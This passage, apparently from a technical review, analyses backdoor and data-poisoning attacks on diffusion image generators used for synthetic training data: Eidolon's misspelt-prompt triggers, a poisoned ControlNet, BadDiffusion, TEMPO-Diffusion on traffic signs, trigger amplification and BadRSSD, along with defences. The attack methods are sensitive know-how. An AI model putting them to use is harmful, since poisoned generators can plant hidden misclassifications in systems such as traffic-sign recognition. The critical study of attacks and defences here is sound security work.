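Eidolon also worked on newer versions of Stable Diffusion, though the evidence is thinner. It reached 97.4% with version 2.1 on one classifier. On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different kind of denoiser and three text encoders, the patch at first leaked into pictures from ordinary prompts, and the attack needed an additional training loss to prevent this. It then succeeded 91.3% of the time in a single test that turned birds into cats, but some pictures looked grainy. Al Nahian and colleagues left out the largest of the three text encoders, so the result may not hold for the complete model.

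### How many misspelt prompts the attack needs

A small number of triggered images is enough to poison a classifier. Al Nahian and colleagues varied the share of prompts containing a trigger word when they generated 10,000 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Prompts with a trigger word | Triggered images among 10,000 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50 | 50.3% |
| 1% | about 100 | 83.5% |
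| 2% | about 200 | 94.2% |
| 5% | about 500 | 99.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 83% throughout, so it would not reveal the attack. The table also shows that the poisoned images account for at least half of the effect at 5%, because success doubled between the lowest dose and the highest. The patch might cause the rest by itself, because the attacker designs it to fool CLIP and it could also fool a classifier never trained on poisoned images.

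Real prompts may not contain enough misspellings. To support their choice of trigger, Al Nahian and colleagues cite research that found 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words in natural writing. However, a misspelling of "cat" occurs only in prompts for cats, which are a tenth of all prompts if there are ten equal classes. If users misspelt the class name 3% of the time, and always in a way the attacker had prepared for, the trigger would appear in 0.3% of all prompts and produce about 30 triggered images, fewer than in any of the tests. For the trigger to appear in 2% of all prompts, users would have to misspell "cat" in one cat prompt out of five. For the default of 5%, they would have to misspell it in one out of two.

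The 5% default is even harder to explain on CIFAR-100. Dividing 20,000 synthetic images equally among 100 classes gives 200 per class, but 5% of the total is 1,000. Unless the percentage has a different meaning there, the target class must have been several times larger than the others, which a user would notice by counting the images in each folder.

Many prompts also come from scripts, which typically insert class names from a list into a fixed sentence. If the list misspells "cat" as "ct", every picture in the cat folder will show something else, and otherwise none will. Occasional misspellings are more likely when people type each prompt by hand, or when a team reuses captions that people wrote online. In the experiments, the researchers scheduled the trigger words at regular intervals, so the results show what a given number of misspellings would do, but not that users would make that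 many.

Al Nahian and colleagues also used triggers that avoid some of these problems. These are correctly spelt words that are common in captions of the target class and rare elsewhere, as "feline" would be for cats. Their average success rate across seven CIFAR-10 classifiers was 98.5%. A language model that writes the prompts and varies the wording could easily use such words, but the attacker has to guess which ones it will use, and they must still appear often enough.

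A user can block the misspellings by checking the class name in every prompt against the official list before generating images, but this would not block "feline". *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) describes NaviT2I, a more general filter that looks for words causing unusually large changes in the generator's neuron activity during the early steps. It worked against several earlier backdoors but predates Eidolon. Other tools inspect the generator itself. One of these, the detector that Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *STEDiff*, found up to 99.8% of backdoors in the paper's own tests.

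### Checking the labels with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can answer written questions about a picture, so it can check thousands of labels with little effort. Al Nahian and colleagues gave one such model, BLIP, 180 of Eidolon's wrongly labelled pictures and asked whether each contained the class on its label. BLIP answered yes for 175 of them (97.2%).

The check worked well against simpler versions of the attack. Only 0.5% of images passed when the patch was a fixed, unoptimised pattern, and 0.6% when the attacker optimised the patch without the autoencoder. Al Nahian and colleagues then trained classifiers on the images that BLIP accepted. The two simpler attacks succeeded 3.4% and 3.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for Eidolon.

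The attacker optimised the patch against CLIP without using BLIP, but it also worked on BLIP, as adversarial patterns often transfer between recognition models. The result depended heavily on the CLIP version, and with a smaller one only 34.8% of the pictures passed. A checker that differs more from CLIP might therefore catch more of them, although the attacker could respond by optimising against several models together.

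It might also help to ask BLIP about every class, not just the labeled one. A picture of a dog with a cat-like patch could reasonably pass as containing a cat, but if BLIP also detects a dog in it, the label is worth checking.

Looking at the pictures is an even simpler check, since the patched dogs still look like dogs. At the lowest dose in the experiments, about 50 of the 1,000 pictures in an equal-sized cat folder would be wrong, and someone who looked at 60 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong picture. At the default dose, half of the folder would be wrong.

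### Purifying the classifier's inputs

Al Nahian and colleagues also tested a defence for users who have already trained a classifier on the poisoned images. ZIP uses a clean diffusion model to purify photographs. If it removes the patch from a photograph, the backdoor does not activate.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 85.6% to 52.6%. The same architecture reached 82.9% clean accuracy when it trained only on the small set of real photographs, so the user would do far better to discard the synthetic images and retrain on the real ones.

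Some of the remaining 18.7% may be ordinary error. But if a classifier that is wrong 47% of the time spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes, it would wrongly answer "cat" only about 5% of the time. The patch therefore probably still had some effect.

Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that classifiers with few real training images are especially sensitive to the distortions a purifier introduces. They ran a single trial with ZIP's default settings, so a gentler setting might preserve more accuracy. They prefer defences that repair the classifier once, partly because a purifier must process every image for as long as the classifier is in use.

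### Poisoning a ControlNet

A conditioning image, like a prompt, can activate a backdoor in an image generator. Users supply this image through a ControlNet, an add-on network that guides a diffusion model. The image might be an edge map, which is a line drawing of the outlines in a photograph, or a posed stick figure. The diffusion model then draws a new picture with the same outlines or pose. Teams that make synthetic data can use this to decide where objects appear.

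The ControlNet works by correcting the diffusion model's noise prediction at every step:

ε̂ = ε_base(zₜ, t) + ε_control(zₜ, t, c)

Here c is the conditioning image. The first term comes from the original diffusion model, which stays unchanged, so only the second term needs training. A ControlNet is therefore easy to make and share. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, counted more than 1,100 versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one with little or no checking.

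Lapid and Dubin's attack poisons the training data of a ControlNet. Normally, each training example pairs a photograph with its edge map. For the poisoned examples, they added a small logo to the photograph, computed a new edge map and then replaced the photograph with a sexually explicit image. The logo's outlines remain in the edge map, so the ControlNet learns to produce the explicit image when an edge map contains them. The attack doesn't change the training loss or the main diffusion model, so comparing that model's checksum with the official one would not reveal the attack.

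The logo can be faint. In the paper's examples, edge detection preserved its outlines clearly even when the logo was almost invisible in the photograph.

Lapid and Dubin used 1,000 training images in each experiment and counted an attack as successful only if the output was explicit and closely resembled the planted image. They tested edge maps with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2. Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, an online summary of the revised paper, adds results for the larger Stable Diffusion XL and for poses. The attack success rates were as follows.

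| Training images | Diffusion model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, edges | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, edges | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet, edges | Stable Diffusion XL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| Celebrity faces, edges | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Celebrity faces, edges | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
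| Celebrity faces, edges | Stable Diffusion XL | 11% | 100% | 84% |
| People, poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80% | 99% | 74% |

Poisoning ten of 1,000 examples (1%) produced success rates between 64% and 98% on the two older models. Stable Diffusion XL resisted the attack at 1% but not at 5%, and nobody has established why. Poisoning more examples did not always raise the success rate. Papernotes attributes the declines at 10% to overfitting, but this does not explain why success on faces with Stable Diffusion 2 fell to 74% and then recovered.

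Lapid and Dubin conclude that the poisoned ControlNets behave normally when the logo is absent. The first version of their paper supports this with image-quality scores for ControlNets at each level of poisoning, but not for an unpoisoned ControlNet. The scores therefore show that ordinary output changes little as poisoning increases, but not how much the first 1% of poisoning changed it.

### What reduces the ControlNet backdoor

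Users can usually choose how strongly the ControlNet influences the picture. Below a strength of 0.4, the backdoor almost never activated. Above 0.5, activation quickly became almost certain in three of the four combinations of model and dataset that Lapid and Dubin tested. Lowering the strength is a poor defence because it also weakens the guidance the user wanted. Changing the number of denoising steps had little effect.

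The first version of the paper called for checks on the origin of conditioning images and for better detection tools, but tested no defence. The revised version tested fine-tuning the poisoned ControlNet on trusted images. According to Papernotes, this reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 25% on faces, but only from 100% to 93% on ImageNet. The suggested reason is that face photographs resemble one another and push the weights in a consistent direction, which overwrites the backdoor, while ImageNet photographs vary more, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out. The ImageNet result is more relevant to most teams that generate training data for a classifier, because they need several kinds of object.

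### Whether a poisoned ControlNet would affect a classifier

Lapid and Dubin did not train any downstream model on the images, and the results Papernotes lists for the revised version also cover only the generator. Their attack would contaminate a synthetic dataset with explicit pictures, which is different from planting a backdoor in a classifier. A standard content filter should catch the pictures, since the researchers used one to count successful attacks. If some got through, the same explicit image would appear under whatever labels the user had requested, adding errors without teaching the classifier to respond to a useful trigger.

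The training method doesn't require the target image to be explicit, so an attacker could choose a less conspicuous one, such as a picture of a dog with a patch, like those Eidolon produces. But a classifier trained on a single repeated picture might not learn to recognise the patch in other photographs, and a varied set of targets would be harder for the ControlNet to learn from a few examples.

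The logo must also reach the user's conditioning images. If a team computes edge maps from photographs collected online, an attacker could publish photographs with the faint logo and hope the team uses them. The attacker would have to get both the poisoned ControlNet and the marked photographs into the same project.

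## Poisoned traffic-sign images without any trigger input: TEMPO-Diffusion

An attack on a data pipeline would be easier if it needed no misspelt prompt or marked photograph. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) presents image generators that return poisoned pictures for a share of ordinary requests for one class, without any trigger from the user. The method grew out of an older kind of backdoor, whose trigger is a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from.

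### BadDiffusion: a trigger in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced this kind of attack as BadDiffusion. The attacker publishes a diffusion model that works normally on random noise but produces one fixed image when the noise contains a certain pattern. In a demonstration with a celebrity-face generator, the pattern was a pair of glasses and the fixed image was a cat.

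For clean training images, the attacker uses the normal formula for adding noise. For poisoned examples, Chou and colleagues changed it to

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here y is the fixed picture, and r is an ordinary training image with the pattern pasted onto it. The middle term is new and adds more of r as t grows and y fades, so the process ends with r plus noise instead of noise alone. The network learns to reverse these steps too, by predicting the noise plus a multiple of r. Removing both leads back to y. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the pattern to the starting noise and then samples normally.

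A network can learn such a cue because the noise is part of its input. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) tested this in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* by replacing the training images with random values, so that only regularities in the noise could help. With properly random noise, the average squared error cannot fall below about 0.184. Some networks trained on noise with a hidden structure had errors below this limit on that noise, but above it on ordinary noise. Shuffling the structured noise values removed most of the advantage, so the networks had learned something about the order of the values.

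Poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training examples was enough for BadDiffusion to work in most tests. The images that the poisoned model generated from ordinary noise were about as good as the clean model's, and sometimes better, so a user who checked their quality by FID before adopting the model would accept it. Chou and colleagues also found by accident that they could disable the backdoor, with little effect on quality, by limiting the model's estimate of the finished image to the valid range of pixel values at each step. They warned that a more advanced attack might get around this defense.

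### Who controls the starting noise

In a data pipeline, the user's own computer generates the starting noise. Aiken and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot access it, so backdoors that rely on a trigger in that noise have little practical value.

Random noise is also unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger covers 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels and raises each of those 48 noise values by one standard deviation. The chance that 48 random values average at least that far above the mean is about one in 500 billion.

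Other researchers have noticed this problem or assumed that it doesn't arise. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) criticised the early attacks for requiring changes to both the training and the sampling procedure. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns graph generators rather than image generators, explicitly assumes that the attacker controls the noise. *TooBad* (2026) makes the trigger harder to see, but the attacker still has to add it to the model's input. *DiffusionHijack* (2026), by You, Zheng and colleagues, shows that an attacker who gets malicious code onto the user's machine can control the noise, but this requires much more access than publishing a model.

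### Confining the attack to a window of steps

TEMPO-Diffusion also uses a pattern in the noise, but only the attacker's own training run has to contain it. The attacker picks one class and a window of noise levels. For the poisoned examples of that class, training depends on the noise level:

- At levels noisier than the window, the network learns to recover an ordinary image.
- Inside the window, the noise contains the pattern, and the network learns to recover a poisoned image.
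- At levels less noisy than the window, the network still learns to recover the poisoned image, but the noise no longer contains the pattern.

The model should therefore behave like a clean one until generation reaches the window. The attacker also puts the pattern into the noise for other classes, but pairs it with ordinary images there. This teaches the network to ignore the pattern unless the user requests the chosen class.

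The attack worked with windows at the start or in the middle of generation but mostly failed with windows at the end. Aiken and colleagues suggest this is because the last denoising steps have too little influence on the image.

### One-to-one, same-class and all-to-one

The poisoned images in the main experiments contain a small magenta square. Suppose the attacker has chosen "speed limit 65", and a user requests pictures of that sign and labels them accordingly. When the backdoor activates, the picture depends on the setting:

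- In the one-to-one setting, it shows one particular other sign, such as a stop sign, with the square on it.
- In the same-class setting, it shows a speed limit 65 sign with the square.
- In the all-to-one setting, it can show any other sign with the square.

Only the same-class attack is clean-label. The other two put wrongly labelled pictures into the training set, as Eidolon does with its misspelt prompts.

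In all three cases, the classifier is trained on the square together with the label "speed limit 65". The attacker can hope that it will later classify a stop sign with a magenta sticker as a speed limit sign. Aiken and colleagues describe the one-to-one attack in the opposite direction, with speed limit signs misclassified as stop signs. That direction doesn't fit labels taken from the request, but their description of the all-to-one attack does.

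### Synthetic traffic signs and the CALISA dataset

Generating pictures of traffic signs is useful because many signs are rare and new ones keep appearing. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) provides synthetic images of 211 German sign classes, compared with 43 classes in the best-known collection of real photographs, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB).

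Ready-made generators for this purpose also exist. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) released a model from Alibaba's mapping division that paints a chosen sign into a real street photograph. Its images raised a standard detection score for rare signs to between 1.23 and 7.40 times the score with real data alone. A team with too few photographs of a sign might well download such a model, which is the situation Aiken and colleagues have in mind.

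TEMPO-Diffusion tests its attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CALISA, a new dataset of Canadian and US traffic signs. CALISA has 40 classes, each with 1,000 training and 200 test images from the street-photo service Mapillary. On average, 39% of a class's images come from Canada. LISA, an older American dataset, covers only San Diego, and a large international dataset is only about 2.5% Canadian. CALISA's classes are also equal in size, while GTSRB's range from 210 to 2,250 images.

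### How often ordinary requests produce poisoned images

The generators fill in a masked box within an existing picture, a method called in-painting. Aiken and colleagues generated images of the chosen class from ordinary random noise and counted how many contained the square. They then trained standard ResNet-50 classifiers on generated images and measured how often the attack succeeded on test images with the square.

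They did this with the standard sampling method and with DDIM, a faster method that many users would prefer.

| Dataset | Setting | Poisoned images, standard | Attack success, standard | Poisoned images, DDIM | Attack success, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5% | 90.6% | 18.0% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 8.8% | 96.5% | 10.2% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 15.0% | 95.0% | 11.7% | 69.4% |
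| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% | 80.3% | 21.9% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 11.5% | 28.4% | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 6.2% | 98.5% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% | 100% | 3.9% | 53.8% |
| CALISA | Same-class | 11.7% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 28.6% |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 18.4% | 86.9% | 14.8% | 96.5% |

The shares of poisoned images cover only requests for the chosen class. Requests for unrelated classes produced the square at most 0.3% of the time in these tests.

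These rates are far too high to come from noise that matched the pattern by chance. More likely, the network trained on poisoned images with no pattern in the noise at the lowest noise levels, so it may have learned to generate them as ordinary members of the class. In the one-to-one test on CIFAR-10, adding the pattern raised the share of poisoned images from 28.5% to only 29.7% with standard sampling, but from 18.0% to 92.2% with DDIM. Standard sampling adds fresh noise at every step, which probably erases the pattern, while DDIM normally adds none.

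The pattern still affects how often the backdoor activates by itself. In an earlier test on GTSRB, a small pattern led to poisoned images in about 15% of ordinary requests and a larger one in about 1%, so an attacker has some control over the rate. The experiments do not include a generator trained in the normal way on the same poisoned images, so it is hard to tell how much the window and the noise pattern add to plain data poisoning.

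Aiken and colleagues call the effect on image quality negligible, and with standard sampling the FID rose by at most 0.22 and often fell. But with DDIM it rose by about 3 in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, which is almost as much as the entire FID of Ho and colleagues' model. With other fast samplers it rose by up to 6.3 on GTSRB.

### What the classifiers learned

The clean baselines had attack success rates between 0.7% and 11.6%, so the poisoned images had an effect. Clean accuracy changed little on the traffic signs, falling by at most 2.2 percentage points on GTSRB and 0.9 on CALISA. It fell by 0.8 to 4.7 points on CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives a fall of about 12% on CIFAR-10, which doesn't match its results table. That figure may refer to a classifier trained on real photographs.

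As with Eidolon, the attack can succeed with very few poisoned images. The CALISA classifiers trained on 1,000 generated images per class, so a rate of 2.7% in one class means about 27 poisoned images among 40,000. The one-to-one attack still succeeded every time. With DDIM, about 39 images would have been poisoned, but the attack succeeded only 54% of the time. The results may therefore vary a good deal between training runs, and Aiken and colleagues report only one figure for each test.

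The one-to-one attack was supposed to affect a single kind of sign, but the classifiers also misread other signs with the square. Aiken and colleagues conclude that, for the classifier, it works as an all-to-one attack. The training set contains no correctly labelled pictures of other signs with the square, so the classifier can predict the label from the square alone and does not need to learn which sign is underneath. They suggest that a future attack could add such pictures, which would make the backdoor more selective and harder to notice.

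The same-class attack was the weakest on traffic signs. A speed limit sign is easy to recognise without the square, so the classifier gains little from relying on the square. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify, with clean accuracy of about 84% compared with 98% for the signs, so the square may have been a more useful clue there. With standard sampling, the same-class attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

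### A visible trigger and small generators

Aiken and colleagues chose a bright magenta square so that a program could easily count the poisoned images, but a user could find them just as easily. In the one-to-one test on CIFAR-10, someone who looked at ten random images from the affected class would have a 97% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At CALISA's rate of 2.7%, they would need to look at about 110 images for a 95% chance. Looking through images is much less work than reconstructing the noise pattern, which the Elijah defence attempts.

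TEMPO-Diffusion says that subtler marks would be possible in a real attack, but does not test any. Lu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because their finer patterns weakened when passed through a generator. A small square also has a practical advantage over a texture spread across the whole image, because an attacker could put it on a real sign as a sticker. The tests used dataset images and did not include stickers on real signs.

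The generators were also small and specialised. Aiken and colleagues adapted a model that Google built for CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixel images, and their largest images, for CALISA, were 128 × 128. Li and colleagues' sign generator has about 1.4 billion parameters, works at 512 × 512 pixels and compresses images before denoising them. Nobody has shown that a window of poisoned steps would work in such a model.

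Finally, the classifiers trained only on generated images, whereas many teams would add generated images to real ones. Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, found that moderate amounts of synthetic data helped with rare classes in X-rays and industrial inspection, and that adding more brought diminishing returns. Real photographs would dilute the poison, but not by much for a rare sign with only 20 to 50 real photographs.

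## Generators trained on data that was already poisoned

A team can poison its own generator by accident if it trains on a public image collection that someone poisoned to attack classifiers. The attacker may never have considered whether a generator would reproduce the trigger. The share of poisoned images could be larger or smaller in the generator's output than in the collection.

Pan, Yao and colleagues investigated this in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023, revised 2024), using poison in the style of BadNets, an early backdoor attack on classifiers. The attacker adds a trigger to images from various classes and relabels them all as the target class. If the target class is "garbage truck", one poisoned example might be a photograph of a church with a small square on it, captioned as a garbage truck. The training images of real garbage trucks don't have the square.

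The main tests used Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on either ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) or Caltech15 (fifteen classes of 200 photographs each). The trigger was either a small black-and-white square or a faint cartoon blended into the photograph.

### Trigger amplification

The relabelled images all end up in one class, so the poisoned share of that class is much higher than the poisoned share of the whole training set. If there are K classes of equal size and a fraction p of all images is poisoned, then

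poisoned share of the target class = Kp / (1 + Kp)

With ten classes, poisoning 10% of the images puts the trigger in half of those labelled "garbage truck", so half is the baseline for comparison with the generator's output. Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 images of the target class in each test and sorted them with separately trained classifiers. The results at 10% poisoning were as follows.

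| Dataset and trigger | Target-class training images with trigger | Generated images with trigger, wrong object | Generated images with trigger, right object | All generated images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 49.6% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| ImageNette, cartoon | 49.6% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Caltech15, square | 60.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |
| Caltech15, cartoon | 60.0% | 52.8% | 20.6% | 73.4% |

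In every test, the trigger was more common in the generated images than in the training images. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. It also happened with a small diffusion model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the trigger's share rose from 50% in the training images to 88% in the generated ones.

Most of the increase comes from images that show the right object with the trigger, a combination absent from the training set. The generator had evidently learned the square as a feature of garbage trucks in general. It also reproduced the wrong labels at roughly their rate in the training data. When Pan and colleagues relabelled images without adding any trigger, 51.8% of the generated "garbage trucks" showed something else, compared with 49.6% in the training data.

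Images of the other classes looked normal, and on ImageNette their FID was 22.9 with or without the poison. More than half of the images generated for the garbage truck class showed other things, so anyone who looked at them would notice the problem immediately.

Much of the amplification seems to come from guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the model predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference. A trigger that appears in only one class is part of that difference, so guidance probably exaggerates it too. In the ImageNette test with the square, 54.6% of the generated images had the trigger at a guidance weight of 1, 73.4% at the weight of 5 used in the main tests, and 77.7% at 10. At a weight of 1, the share was only 5 percentage points higher than in the training data.

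Lu and colleagues used weaker guidance, which may partly explain why they found that generators trained on half-poisoned classes weakened the attack. They also measured the classifier's attack success rate instead of counting triggers, and a trigger can appear in many images but be too distorted to work well.

### The phase transition

The share of poisoned training images also affects whether generated images with the trigger show the right object. Most did when 1% of the ImageNette training images were poisoned, but at 10% most showed the wrong object. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition and place it at about 5%.

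This is likely because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, while the objects vary. The model can learn to associate the square with garbage trucks from a few poisoned examples, but it needs more before it regularly draws churches and golf balls when prompted for a garbage truck.

The change in the data is less sharp than the name suggests. Pan and colleagues tested only four levels of poisoning, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. When the trigger was a square, the share of generated images that showed both the right object and the trigger fell from 37.6% to 24.4% on Caltech15 between 5% and 10% poisoning, but rose from 16.4% to 19.4% on ImageNette. The threshold probably also depends on the number of classes, because the same overall amount of poison makes up more of the target class when there are more classes.

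### Poisoning images that the generator memorises

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly, especially images that appear several times in the training set. Pan and colleagues compared generators trained on data where the trigger was added to random images with generators trained on data where it was added to duplicated images. Poisoning the duplicates made the generator copy its training images more closely, as measured by a network built to detect copies.

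It also made the poison slightly more effective. Across two datasets and two poisoning levels, the share of generated images showing the wrong object with the trigger rose by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, and the share showing the right object with the trigger rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. An attacker gains a little by choosing images that occur many times in a collection. Removing duplicates before training would eliminate that advantage but not the rest of the attack.

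### Training a classifier on the generated images

Below the transition, a generated image with the trigger usually has a correct label. Pan and colleagues therefore suggested defending the classifier by training it on the poisoned generator's output instead of the poisoned photographs. They tested this with equal numbers of images and added a third trigger, a slight warping of the whole picture. The table shows the attack success rate after training on the original photographs, then after training on the generated images.

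| Dataset and trigger | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.7% → 0.9% | 98.6% → 14.7% | 99.7% → 52.5% |
| ImageNette, cartoon | 67.5% → 0.9% | 88.4% → 8.0% | 97.2% → 10.8% |
| ImageNette, warping | 97.2% → 1.6% | 99.3% → 1.9% | 99.7% → 3.2% |
| Caltech15, square | 96.1% → 1.5% | 98.7% → 8.3% | 99.9% → 10.4% |
| Caltech15, cartoon | 81.4% → 42.3% | 91.8% → 42.7% | 95.5% → 65.8% |
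| Caltech15, warping | 91.0% → 30.5% | 98.6% → 35.2% | 99.8% → 51.6% |

The attack became weaker in every test, but at 1% poisoning its success rate fell below 2% in only four of six cases. The transition does not fully explain the pattern. On ImageNette, the warping trigger almost stopped working even at 5% poisoning, perhaps because the generator could not reproduce the distortion accurately.

The results also depend on the classifier. The table is for ResNet-50, but the first version of *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* gives ImageNette results for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. At 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on both. At 5%, the cartoon trigger succeeded 50.6% of the time on VGG-16 and 68.0% on DenseNet-121, compared with about 11% on ResNet-50.

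The defence reduced clean accuracy from about 99% to between 91.5% and 97.1% on ImageNette, and from almost 100% to about 90% on Caltech15. Pan and colleagues call this a slight drop, but about one clean image in ten is misclassified on Caltech15. They also appear to have started from classifiers already trained on ImageNet, which contains all the ImageNette classes. Such a classifier has less need of a trigger to recognise a garbage truck than one trained from scratch.

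A more basic problem is that a trigger can do harm even when the label is correct. A clean-label attacker would plant exactly this kind of image, such as a garbage truck with a square on it, labelled "garbage truck". When Pan and colleagues trained a generator on clean-label poison at a 5% rate, 82% of its target-class images had the trigger and all of them showed the right object. They considered this too weak to be a real attack on the generator, and they did not report training a classifier on its images. But Lu and colleagues' classifiers learned a backdoor from images of this kind. Replacing photographs with generated images is therefore most promising when the poison is mislabelled and rare, but the user generally doesn't know whether it is either.

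Amplification may be more useful for finding poison. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on the training images and on the generated ones, and scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.252. A team that found triggers this way would learn that its training set was poisoned, but would still have to find the poisoned images in it.

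### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A team can also avoid training a separate classifier and let the diffusion model recognise images itself. For an image x, such a diffusion classifier picks the label with the smallest noise-prediction error, averaged over many samples and levels of noise:

ŷ = the label y that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²

The method uses Bayes' rule, p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y). The error is small when the image is likely for the given label, so the method uses the error as a proxy for p(x | y). If all labels are equally common, p(y) makes no difference.

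The backdoor still affects such a classifier. Suppose the input is a church with the square. A poisoned model predicts the noise where the square is well when given the label "garbage truck" but badly when given "church", because it has not learned to associate the square with churches. If this advantage for "garbage truck" outweighs its errors in the rest of the image, the classifier chooses that label.

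Pan and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out the largest errors before averaging, since many of them should come from the trigger area. They compared the results on CIFAR-10 with the square trigger to those of an ordinary classifier, ResNet-18. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Poisoned training images | ResNet-18 | Diffusion classifier | Without largest 1% of errors | Without largest 5% | Without largest 10% |
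|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 23.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 100% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 100% | 98.6% | 75.8% | 52.8% | 45.7% |

Without the filter, the diffusion classifier was much more robust only at 1% poisoning. The filter helped at every poisoning level, but leaving out the largest 10% of errors reduced clean accuracy from about 95% to 91–92%. A small square is also the easiest kind of trigger to filter out, and the tests did not include triggers such as stripes or a faint texture, which would spread the error across the whole image.

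*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives a reason to expect some robustness. Once an ordinary classifier finds a shortcut that gives the right answers, its loss becomes small, so further training does little to make it learn anything else. A generative model has to learn the whole image. In a test on bird photographs with often misleading backgrounds, a generative classifier based on a diffusion model was 79.4% accurate on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.2% for a standard classifier.

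The study did not test poisoning, and its mathematical analysis suggests that the protection has limits. Generative classifiers rely more on the features that agree most consistently with the label. In the study's simplified model, the shortcut was right 90% of the time and the genuine feature was more reliable. When the genuine feature was noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one. A BadNets trigger appears only with the target label, which makes it a very consistent feature and may explain why the unfiltered diffusion classifier failed at 5% and 10% poisoning.

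### Damaged 3D shapes and a GAN

In later work on a different generator, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) found that generation made poisoning worse. Their paper, *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, studied point clouds, the sets of 3D points that self-driving cars get from laser scanners. They used computer-made shapes of two kinds of object and randomly deleted half of the points from some of the training shapes of one kind. They kept the labels correct and used no trigger. The attacker's goal was to make the classifier miss that kind of object.

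Lazrag and colleagues trained one classifier on the original shapes, including the damaged ones. They also trained a GAN on those shapes, then trained a second classifier on a set of the same size in which the GAN's output replaced the originals. They defined attack success as the number of additional missed objects divided by the number of test samples, and averaged five runs.

| Damaged training shapes | Attack success, original shapes | Attack success, GAN shapes |
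|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half of the 600 test samples were of the targeted kind, so 17.6% of all samples means that the poisoning made the second classifier miss about 35% of the targeted objects. With the original shapes, the poisoning made it miss about 12% of them.

Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation can increase the number of poisoned samples, but they measured only the classifier's mistakes, not the number of damaged shapes in the GAN's output. The damaged shapes may instead have made all of the GAN's output slightly worse. The first classifier's training data still included many intact shapes, whereas the second classifier's examples of the targeted kind were all generated.

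The poison also differs from the one Pan and colleagues studied, which could explain the opposite result. Their poisoned images had wrong labels, and the generator weakened the backdoor by often drawing the object the label named. Here the labels are correct and the shapes are damaged, so the generator has no labelling errors to undo.

### BadRSSD: a backdoor in the model's features

Some recognition systems use a diffusion model only for its internal features, and train a small classifier on those. The diffusion model can learn the features from unlabelled images, so an attacker has no labels to change. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in such a model, but the method required control of the model's training, and poisoned data alone would not be enough.

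The model compresses patches of an image, adds noise and learns to reconstruct the original. For images with a small grey box, the attacker shifts the compressed version until it matches that of a chosen target image, and trains the model to reconstruct the target. Another loss term keeps the features of different images spread out, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. A classifier later trained on these features can inherit the backdoor even if its training photographs are clean and correctly labelled, because the model treats any image with the box as if it were the target image. Lu and colleagues' zero-shot test instead used a clean feature extractor and poisoned training images.

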